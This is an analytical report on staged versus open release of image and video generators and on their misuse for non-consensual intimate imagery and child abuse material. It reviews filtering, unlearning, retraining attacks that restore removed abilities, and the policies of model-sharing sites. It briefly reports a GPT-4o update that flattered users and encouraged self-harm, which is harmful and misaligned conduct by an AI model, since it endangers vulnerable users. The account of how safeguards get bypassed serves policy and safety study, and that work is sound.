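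Shevlane thinks that selective disclosure generally fails for technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information lets someone do only the good things. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the code that turned its calculations into text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't use the chatbot at all unless they found substitute code, which let them use it without restriction. The developer also cannot take information back, and the people who receive it can pass it on.

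Under structured access, the developer keeps the model file on its own servers and lets people use the model under two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to escape those rules, which would otherwise have little effect.

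Structured access concentrates power in companies that also want to sell the service, as Shevlane acknowledges. A counterargument is that an open release lets everyone use a model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could set rules for a hosted service, but nobody can set them for a file that people already have. This counterargument holds only if outside bodies do set the rules, because otherwise the company decides alone, as OpenAI did.

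### The gradient of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the choices on a scale. Irene Solaiman had been the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report and had since joined the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The scale has six levels:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps, with time between them to study the risks.
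3. Hosted: people use it through the developer's own website or app.
4. Cloud or API: other programs can also send it requests, and the developer may allow limited retraining.
5. Downloadable: people can run the model themselves, but the developer may keep the training data or other parts.
6. Fully open: everything is available, including the data and code.

The middle levels, from hosted to downloadable, can also be open to everyone or limited to approved users. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and spreads power more widely, but makes misuse harder to control. Solaiman recommends no single level. Staged release fits awkwardly on the scale because it describes a change over time, while the other five levels describe a state. GPT-2 went from closed to downloadable without passing through the hosted levels, where OpenAI could have reversed a mistake.

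*Beyond Release* (2025) argues that who benefits or suffers from a system depends not only on its level of release but also on the resources people need to use it, how easily they can use it and how useful it is to them. For image tools, the gradient does not capture, for example, how much easier misuse becomes when someone puts a downloadable model behind a simple website.

### What a staged release needs

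The first stage has to be reversible, which in practice means hosting the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The weights must also stay secure during the hosted stage. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release began.

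Staged release also requires someone to measure misuse between stages and be free to report bad results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access, partly so that testers can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing it. For image and voice models, monitoring forums, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, would be a poor substitute for checking samples of the model's output and giving people outside the service a way to report pictures of themselves.

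Finally, the developer needs a rule for stopping, and should write it before the first stage, while it has less to lose by following it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the general form, in which the developer reassesses the risk after adding safeguards and, if it is still unacceptable, adds more, halts the release or recalls the model. The GPT-2 release had no threshold for doing this, but an image company could decide in advance, for example, what rate of sexualised edits of real people in a random sample would make it switch off photo uploads.

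Large developers still release models in stages. OpenAI, for example, tried its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, with a small group of partners before deciding on wider access. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that seven companies described their release stages and seven disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk. Google said that it may start with internal testing, move to trusted outside testers and then open a model to a small share of its users. Staged releases also serve commercial purposes, such as comparing versions of a product, and a published list of stages does not show whether a company has ever stopped at one.

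Examples of staged release are harder to find for open-weight models, whose weights can't be recalled once published. Casper and colleagues list staging as one of five kinds of technical safeguard for these models, but still treat it as an open research problem. Kamachee and colleagues suggest starting with a beta test or a hosted retraining service, so that the developer can see how people abuse the model and fix it before publishing the weights. They found that developers of popular open video models rarely report such measures.

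## DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion: a hosted model and a downloadable one

OpenAI and Stability AI released image generators within five months of each other in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and widened access over about six months. Stability AI, a London start-up, put the weights of Stable Diffusion online for anyone to download. Both models could turn a sentence into a convincing picture, so the releases allow a fairly direct comparison between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

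### How OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022. In May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, in July it announced that it would invite a million people, and in September it removed the waiting list. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages, but with DALL-E 2 it could change the rules between stages, including for people who already had access.

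OpenAI used that freedom to tighten its rules on faces. At first it only asked users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. By July the service rejected both uploaded photographs containing realistic faces and requests for a public figure's likeness, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Other filters blocked violent, adult and political pictures. Michigan Public (2022) reported that people who kept trying to break the rules could lose their accounts.

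OpenAI's ban on uploading faces probably did the most to prevent NCII of private people, because it stopped users from uploading a photograph of, say, a colleague. The company presented the ban as a measure against deceptive content and did not mention sexual abuse.

Hosting also let OpenAI estimate how often users broke its rules. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over three million images by mid-May. The system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts. That is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The rate excludes violations the system failed to flag, and it comes from a small group of users whom OpenAI had largely chosen.

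Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anybody used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people at scale, although researchers did get some sexual images past its filters. This record is less impressive than it looks because few people had access until July, and from late August anyone who wanted to abuse an image generator could use a free one without risking an account ban.

OpenAI's risk document for DALL-E 2, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, also acknowledged that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology. Filters on OpenAI's servers could not prevent that.

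### What OpenAI removed from the training data

Besides filtering requests and finished pictures, OpenAI tried to limit what DALL-E 2 could draw by removing sexual and violent pictures from the hundreds of millions in its training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how staff defined each category and collected a few hundred examples of pictures that did and did not belong to it. They used these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. People then labelled pictures that the classifier was likely to get wrong, and staff trained it again.

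OpenAI set the final classifier to discard doubtful pictures. This removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the discarded pictures broke no rule. The company accepted this because a developer can always train a model on more data later, but removing what it has already learned is much harder.

To check the filter, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the full data and another on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit pictures, but it also underrepresented women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. The filter had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that this happened because web pictures show women in sexual contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also be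 biased.

OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had removed at higher rates. If a filter leaves half the cat photos but only a quarter of the dog photos, training can count each remaining dog photo twice to restore the balance. OpenAI automated the weighting with another classifier, which estimated the probability *p* that a picture came from the unfiltered collection. Each picture's weight was *p*/(1 − *p*), so a picture with *p* = 0.8 counted four times. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" differed from the original by only about 1%.

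OpenAI later decided it had filtered its training data too broadly. For DALL-E 3, it loosened the general filters on sexual and violent pictures and kept narrower ones for graphic material, partly to gain training data and partly to reduce the bias against women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists the safeguards that compensated for the looser filters. ChatGPT refused some requests and removed public figures' names from others, and a new classifier checked each picture before the user saw it. During development, OpenAI raised the classifier's detection rate from 1.6% to 78.1% on 64 difficult test pictures, many with only a small offensive area.

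OpenAI can tolerate a weaker data filter because it has these other ways of catching a bad picture that the developer of an open-weight model lacks.

### Stability AI's case for openness

Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, building on their earlier research. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits the company's team and two open research communities with supporting them. Stability AI gave the model to researchers first, then published the weights for everyone on 22 August 2022.

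Stable Diffusion's public release came with a licence and a safety classifier. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explained that the licence made users responsible for legal and ethical use and had to accompany any copy. The classifier was on by default and removed pictures that "may not be desired by the model user", but users could "readily" adjust it. Such a filter can spare users images they don't want to see, but it doesn't protect a woman whose photograph someone wants to misuse, because that person decides whether to run it.

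Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that Stability AI had tested before release whether the model could generate NCII. The company had trained the model on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web pictures that contained pornography. In December 2023, researchers reported that the collection also contained CSAM. LAION, which compiled the collection, published a cleaned version in August 2024, two years after the Stable Diffusion models trained on the original became public.

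Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, defended the release in an interview with the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (Taipei Times, 2022). He was more worried about the public's access to AI than about harm from his software, and he did not want control "determined by a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". He had a point, because a few companies were deciding what everybody else could illustrate. Google had decided not to release its own generator, Imagen, because of possible misuse, and DALL-E 2 refused to draw politically sensitive subjects such as the war in Ukraine.

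Mostaque's other arguments are weaker. He expected 99% of users to have good intentions. Even if he was right, with as many users as DALL-E 2 had in September 2022, the other 1% would be 15,000 people, and each could target many victims. He also thought that fake pictures would become common anyway and that people would learn to distrust what they saw, much as Zhang had argued in the debate over GPT-2. But fake nudes can still harm their victims when viewers have learned to distrust pictures.

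Olson objected that there was little sign of oversight. Mostaque told her that several thousand developers and supporters had used a chat forum to discuss when it would be safe to release the model. That is some consultation, but supporters are poorly placed to judge the risk to people who will never use the product.

The benefits of openness came quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* reported in the week of the release that people were already building free tools on the model, including a plug-in for the design program Figma. The model needed about seven gigabytes of graphics memory, so a good home computer could run it for free, while DALL-E 2's users paid $15 for about 460 pictures once their free credits ran out.

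Some benefits that people credited to openness did not depend on it. *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* praised Stability AI and described how image generators help people who have ideas but cannot draw, such as a parent making pictures of pandas for a daughter. That parent could have used either DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion. Open weights matter to people who want to build on a model without asking permission, keep their pictures private or study how the model works. Kamachee and colleagues, who strongly criticize Stability AI's safeguards, still count open safety research and a wider spread of power among the advantages of open weights.

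### From a general model to pictures of private people

On its own, Stable Diffusion was a poor tool for abusing a private person. It had learned many famous faces from images on the web, but not the faces of an abuser's classmates or colleagues. Early abusers mostly made pictures of celebrities.

Within months, other people added what the model lacked, and none of them needed Stability AI's consent. With the personalisation method of September 2022, users could teach the model a new face from a handful of photographs. Other techniques altered part of an existing picture, so users could start from an ordinary photograph of a clothed person. Hobbyists fine-tuned copies of the model on pornography and shared them, which spared others the training. Developers then built these tools into simple websites and apps, where a customer with no technical knowledge could upload a picture and receive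 a fake nude within minutes.

Nudification tools had been spreading since 2017, and skilled people had faked nudes in Photoshop before that. The added risk of the 2022 release was therefore that it removed the need for skill and time and made the results more consistently realistic.

Kamachee and colleagues collected figures showing rapid growth after the release. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted 34 services selling synthetic NCII, whose websites received more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Spam linking to such services had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of that year. Graphika also found 52 Telegram groups that gave access to these services, with at least a million users in total. ActiveFence, an online safety company, estimated that discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023.

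Some visitors to nudification sites may not have made a picture, and the same person may have visited several sites. The 24 million figure shows how large the trade had become, but Kamachee and colleagues give no visitor count for these services from before August 2022, so the figure can't establish how much of the trade Stable Diffusion caused.

For children, the most widely cited figure comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American hotline for reports of child exploitation. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, about fourteenfold. The count includes more than images, such as written guides to grooming children and reports about nudification apps. A single report may not correspond to one picture or one child, and the total also depends on how diligently companies look for such material and report it.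 The increase is too large to dismiss, but it is not a fourteenfold increase in AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

In November 2022, three months after the first release, Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, as OpenAI had done with its own model. Mostaque's reason was child protection. An image model can combine things it has only seen separately, so one trained on images of both children and pornography may be able to produce CSAM. Mostaque told users that the choice was to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual content). The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that he chose to remove the sexual content.

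The filter was strict enough to remove many pictures that were probably harmless. The developers set the cut-off for the detector's "unsafe" score at 0.1, which they call "conservative" on a Microsoft-hosted model card for the Stable Diffusion 2.x family.

Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, reported that users called the filtering of sexual content censorship, and one community planned to raise money for a model without restrictions. Mostaque answered that critics could train the sexual content back in, and compared the model to a pizza base to which people could add their own toppings. He was describing an open-weight model accurately, and conceding that the filter could not stop anyone who wanted to undo it.

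The new version had other problems. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a caption into numbers that guide the picture. Mostaque said that OpenAI's encoder had recognized many celebrities and artists and that the replacement, built by LAION, did not. The strict filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, and the company relaxed the filter in version 2.1 but still removed adult content.

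Kamachee and colleagues use this history to examine whether filtering reduces abuse. For each generation of the model, they counted the fine-tuned variants on Civitai, a model-sharing site. Their ratio is the number of variants tagged as sexual divided by the number of other variants, so 0.49 means roughly one sexual variant for every two others, or about a third of all variants. The last two columns use the number of other variants, which is the number of sexual variants divided by the ratio.

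| Model | Sexual variants | Ratio of sexual to other | Other variants (calculated) | Sexual share of all (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x, August 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x, November 2022 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 | 17% |
| SDXL, July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 | 41% |

The number of sexual variants fell about 200-fold between Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, which Kamachee and colleagues present as a success for data filtering. But the number of other variants also fell, by about 80-fold, so the ratio of sexual to other variants fell about 2.5-fold. If 2.x had been just as unpopular but had kept the same mix as 1.x, it would have had about 455 sexual variants instead of 186.

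Most of the fall therefore came with a collapse in all use of the model, and its meaning depends on what caused that collapse. The filter may have caused it. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people abandoned 2.0 because it could not make sexual content, and if sexual content attracted many of the hobbyists who also made other variants, they may all have stayed away together. People may also have disliked 2.x because it drew people badly and could no longer reproduce the likenesses of celebrities or the styles of artists. The change of encoder was a separate decision from the filter, and an equally strict filter on an otherwise better model might have had much less effect. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed, but their data cannot separate these causes.

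They also searched Civitai for sexual pictures. Three search terms returned a total of 128 results for 2.x, at least 179,345 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. The last two figures are minimums because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per term. The researchers give no comparable count of non-sexual pictures, so the results don't show how much of the gap is due to 2.x being less popular overall.

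The low numbers for 2.x also don't mean there was less abuse overall, since anyone disappointed by 2.0 could keep using 1.x. A filter on the first release would probably have helped much more, because abusers would have had no comparable open model to fall back on, though someone would still have tried to train sexual content into it.

SDXL, released in July 2023, had the highest ratio of the three. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual content after the backlash. They infer this largely from how people used the model, because the company's technical report gave no details. The inference is plausible, but because it relies on usage, SDXL cannot also serve as independent evidence that unfiltered data leads to sexual use. The remaining comparison is between one family that Stability AI is known to have filtered and one that it is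 known not to have filtered, and the two differ in many other ways.

These counts all cover sexual content in general, which Kamachee and colleagues use as a proxy for NCII because searching for NCII itself would be legally and ethically hazardous. The proxy can overstate or understate harm. Many sexual variants produce images of cartoon characters or invented people and harm no specific person, while a variant that reproduces a real woman's face may carry no sexual tag and become dangerous when someone combines it with a sexual one. The comparison is reasonable evidence of which models people find useful for pornography, but weaker evidence of how many people those models harmed.

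### How much protection a data filter gives

Laboratory tests can avoid some of these problems, because researchers can train the same model with and without a filter. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, did this for the other option in Mostaque's choice, removing pictures of children from the training data. Child-safety organisations recommend doing so whenever the data includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

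Finding the pictures of children was already difficult. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors. The best found 94% of the pictures that contained a child, but it wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not. If 7% of a training collection of two billion pictures showed children, more than eight million pictures of children would remain after filtering with that detector.

They then trained small image models from scratch on two public collections, with and without filtering. Since they could not test for CSAM itself, they tested a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether each picture showed it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. They used this formula to calculate how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of success. With the filtered models,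 a user would need at most 12, which implies a success rate of at least about 22% per attempt.

The filter made a difference, since raters were significantly less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed what the user wanted. But a user can make a dozen attempts in a few minutes. After the researchers briefly trained the filtered models further, which anyone with the weights can do, a user needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model.

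A better detector would not solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The model could not draw the character from any description they tried, but after further training on a small set of pictures, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The researchers conclude that filtering gives limited protection to a hosted model and none to an open-weight one.

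"None" may be too strong in practice, because even brief retraining takes effort that a curious teenager might not make. The tests were also limited to glasses and small models. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to misuse, because more unwanted pictures would get past the filter and the models would be better at combining what they had learned. They also note that other researchers obtained sexually explicit pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.x despite its filter.

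Filtering also makes models less useful to honest users. It removed about 27% of the pictures in each collection, and a model trained on one of the filtered collections became worse at drawing playgrounds. The most drastic filter removes all pictures of people. OpenAI's researchers once did this for a version of GLIDE and could no longer get it to draw anybody.

The most relevant result for NCII is that filtering made no significant difference to how well a model learned a particular person's appearance from a few photographs. An abuser needs a model that can generate nudity and learn a person's face, and removing nudity from the training data takes away only the first ability.

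On a hosted service, even a modest filter helps when combined with other safeguards. If a user needs a dozen attempts to get past it, the developer has a dozen chances to block a request or close the account. For open-weight models, Kamachee and colleagues describe methods designed to suppress a finished model's ability to make sexual content and to resist attempts to train it back in. Most current methods are brittle, though a few recent ones have held up under a limited amount of retraining.

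Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless think filtering is worthwhile for open models because it forces abusers to do extra work. But once one hobbyist has retrained a filtered model and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it without doing that work. How much a filter protects people therefore depends partly on whether anyone is willing to host the retrained model.

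## Open video models and the sites that share them

In 2025 the developers of video generators had to decide, as Stability AI had in 2022, whether to publish their models' weights. A video generator makes a short clip from a written description, and many can also animate the person in a still photograph. OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo and Runway's Gen-4 run on their developers' servers. The Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of its Wan 2.x models, and several other developers did the same.

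Video models that can start from a photograph make abuse easier. Someone misusing the first Stable Diffusion had to train it on a private person's face before it could draw them. Many video models need only one photograph for the face, so the model only has to generate the sexual content. Developers can still influence how well a model does that before they release it.

### Thirteen videos, then 3,440

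The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, found 13 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). IWF announced this as a 26,362% rise, a percentage that is so large because the 2024 count was so small. The final count for 2025 was 3,443, or about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos reported in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

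*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) reports that analysts found 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, only 14% more than the year before. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills, and about 4,600 stills in 2025, so the number of stills found fell by roughly a third while videos rose from almost none. Some offenders may have switched to video once the tools were good enough, since the first fully synthetic video the IWF saw, in early 2024, looked more like a choppy series of photographs. The totals also depend on where analysts look. Stills have since risen again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 against 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

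The videos are still a serious development. The charity placed 65% of them in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Its counts don't include which models offenders used, so we can't tell from them how much of the rise came from open-weight models.

### Ten open models on Reddit and Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues approached that question indirectly, by counting how often each model comes up online. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025 and grouped them into ten families. They then checked whether they could count results on more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups. Most offered no counts, which left Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models to evade its moderation.

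The researchers searched for each model family's name in three general Reddit forums about AI pictures and video and in three sexual ones, each with over 100,000 members, and calculated each family's share of the results. Wan 2.x had 15.8% of the results in the general forums and 40.1% in the sexual ones, a share 2.54 times as large. These figures measure how much people discuss each family, so they don't show that 40% of what people make with Wan 2.x is sexual.

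For Civitai and the archive, the researchers searched with the adult filter off and then on, and took the difference as the number of sexual variants. The table shows their results alongside what each developer had reported about preventing sexual misuse.

| Model family | Share of general Reddit results | Share of sexual Reddit results | Reddit ratio | Ratio for variants on Civitai and archive | What the developer reported |
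|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 | 1.50 | One sentence on filtering training data |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 1.90 | 0.89 | Licence bans NCII |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 0.70 | 0.67 | Licence bans NCII |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 2.33 | Nothing |
| SeedVR2 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.82 | Nothing |
| CogVideoX | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.85 | Filtering and tests, by email, without details |
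| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 7.7% | 2.3% | 0.30 | 0.71 | Licence bans NCII |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 10.1% | 4.7% | 0.46 | No data | Licence bans NCII |
| Cosmos | 6.0% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.83 | Tests for sexual content and CSAM; licence bans NCII |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | Nothing |

Two families, Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, account for about 86% of the results in the sexual forums, which is good evidence that a few models dominate. Kamachee and colleagues also include HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video in their list of four families that people use disproportionately for sexual content, but the evidence for these two is mixed. LTX-Video has a high ratio for variants but almost no presence in the sexual forums. HunyuanVideo's ratio is below 1 in both columns and above 1 only in a separate count of finished videos on Civitai, where it was 1.48.

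Wan 2.x is the only family above 1 on every measure, though the strength of the evidence varies by site. Among the four families with data, it accounted for 90.6% of the ordinary finished videos on Civitai and 94.1% of the sexual ones, so people there were using it for nearly everything. The Reddit figures are better evidence that people were drawn to it for sexual use in particular.

The method has other weaknesses. A search result may be a complaint or a request for help, and short names such as "Wan" and "SVD" can match unrelated posts. The study covers only English-language sites and leaves out videos made by combining image generators with animation tools, which make up a substantial fraction of AI videos online. Like the Stable Diffusion counts, it uses sexual content as a proxy for NCII, though Kamachee and colleagues saw no sign that sexual use of these video models leans towards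 cartoons.

### What the developers disclosed

None of the ten developers reported staging the release, removing a learned ability from the finished model, making the model resist retraining, or testing what it could do after someone retrained it for misuse. Five had a licence that prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but they cannot enforce it once someone has downloaded the model. The researchers wrote to all ten and received one short reply, from the CogVideoX team. Some developers work in countries where English is not the official language and may have published more in other languages.

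A developer that reported nothing may still have taken precautions, but outsiders cannot tell which measures work unless developers report them. In this sample, what developers reported does not predict how people used the models. Alibaba said it had filtered its training data, but Wan 2.x still became a favourite for sexual video. Mochi 1's developers reported nothing, and the model has some of the lowest ratios in the table. Cosmos's developer reported the most, but the model is for robotics and simulation, so its near absence from the sexual forums may have little to do with the tests. Quality, price, and the hardware a model needs probably matter at least as much.

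Developers also have a reason to say little about their safeguards, because describing them invites criticism. Kamachee and colleagues expect this silence to continue without outside pressure.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can rely only on safeguards built into the model. The first of these is filtering the training data, which works until someone trains the missing material back in.

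The developer can also train the finished model to lose an ability, which researchers call unlearning. The aim is to stop the model from producing sexual content while keeping it good at everything else. Most research on this concerns image models, but the same methods apply to video. Most of these methods are brittle. Users can sometimes recover the ability with unusual wording, and a short round of retraining on a few examples often brings it back. This is probably because unlearning suppresses the output without erasing everything the model learned.

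Some newer methods are designed to make the model resist that retraining. In 2025, Kamachee and colleagues described one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) and still let the model learn from harmless ones. This improves on methods that fail quickly, and it may be enough to stop a curious teenager. The result doesn't show whether it would stop a determined person who trains for longer or tries another approach.

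A developer can find out whether its safeguards work by testing the model after adversarial fine-tuning. Its staff retrain a copy of the model as an abuser would, then measure what it can produce and how much effort the retraining took. Ordinary tests, in which staff only send requests to the unmodified model, miss the main danger of an open release. Testing after fine-tuning adds no protection, and the results go out of date as retraining gets cheaper, but before releasing a model it cannot recall, a company can use the test to learn that a safeguard will not last. Some developers of open language models already test this way.

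Testing whether a model can generate CSAM is also legally difficult, because a tester who produces an illegal image may commit a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal defence that would let AI developers and designated bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) run these tests. Developers can already test for adult sexual content without this defence.

As with data filtering, once one person shares a retrained copy of a model, others can use it without doing the retraining themselves. On Civitai alone, users trained 446,000 small add-on models in 2024, according to the site. How easily people can get these variants therefore depends a lot on which ones the model-sharing sites agree to host.

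### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

Civitai had about 3 million registered users by late 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants that reproduce real people, mostly on Civitai. About 96% of the variants depicted women, and users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022.

The site had already tried a narrower rule in August 2024, when it banned bounties (paid requests) for depictions of real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, which Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer published in January 2026, covers 4,847 bounties from before and after the ban, between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers found 323 requests for depictions of real people, and such requests were still on the site when they wrote.

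Before and after the rule, Civitai relied on a notice on some of these pages. It allowed only non-sexual, non-commercial images and gave the person depicted a way to request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the 299 requests that were not openly sexual but on only 58.3% of the 24 that were. The gap is worrying, though it rests on ten pages without the notice. To request removal, a woman must also know that a stranger has offered money for her likeness.

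Sexual bounties paid only $6.00 on average and others $5.30. About 62% of all bounties asked for a fine-tuned variant rather than a picture, so a few dollars could buy a tool that anyone else could reuse. The most active fifth of deepfake requesters posted 56% of those requests, so moderators could enforce a site's rules against much of this activity by reviewing a small number of accounts.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Researchers and journalists had documented the abuse for years without prompting such a ban, so the threat to Civitai's income seems to have led to it.

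Users responded by archiving the banned models, and by July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, but it enforced this rule slowly. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed only some of the models the journalists had sent it links to. Kamachee and colleagues note that some remained available for nearly five months despite several requests.

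The 5,000 models on Hugging Face are roughly a seventh of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so most of the collection did not simply move there. But users may have saved the most popular models first, others survive on archive sites, and nobody has measured how many people stopped looking. The ban surely made these models harder to find, though how much abuse it prevented is unknown.

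Later measurements suggest that both sites still have much to do. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched them for words common in the names of abusive models and found over 29,000 results, most on Civitai. Several of the words are ordinary, so the count is only a reason to look more closely.

Hugging Face also runs Spaces, small web apps built by outsiders that let visitors use a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European watchdog AI Forensics, tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces by prompting each, in plain words, to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so. Only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

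Model-sharing sites usually defend themselves by saying that they store files and cannot see what people do with them. That defence is weaker for Spaces, because Hugging Face can restrict a model running as a Space or switch it off, much as a developer can with a model it hosts. On 30 July 2026 a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress asked the company what review it had applied before such tools became public. A week later AI Forensics, a small watchdog, described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Hugging Face, which is valued at several billion dollars, could also build such a test.

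### How much one more release adds

Open weights also have a more general defence. Abusers already have other tools, the argument goes, so a developer should answer only for what its own release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
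2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. For example, showing that an AI model gives out dangerous biological information proves little if the same information is on the public internet. For software that finds security flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, partly because defenders can use the same software to find and fix the flaws first.

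Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite result for NCII, citing real incidents and concluding that open models posed considerable marginal risk. The existing risk was substantial, because people had long faked nudes with Photoshop, and an earlier Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. The main defence was taking images down after they had spread. Open models could also learn a specific person's appearance, they made the work easy for people without skill, and their safeguards were far easier to get round than those of hosted models.

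They thought it was usually not feasible to keep general-purpose image models out of circulation, because many run on a laptop or a phone. They called a crackdown on the distribution of models tailored for non-consensual intimate imagery both feasible and warranted. Civitai took roughly that step a year later.

The estimated risk of a release depends heavily on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues compared open models as a group with the tools that came before them. A developer in 2026 is more likely to compare its new model with the open models already online, and may then find very little added risk using the same six steps. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that abusers will go on misusing the models already released, even if future ones have robust safeguards. That point can easily lead to the argument that one company's restraint is useless once its rivals have released their models.

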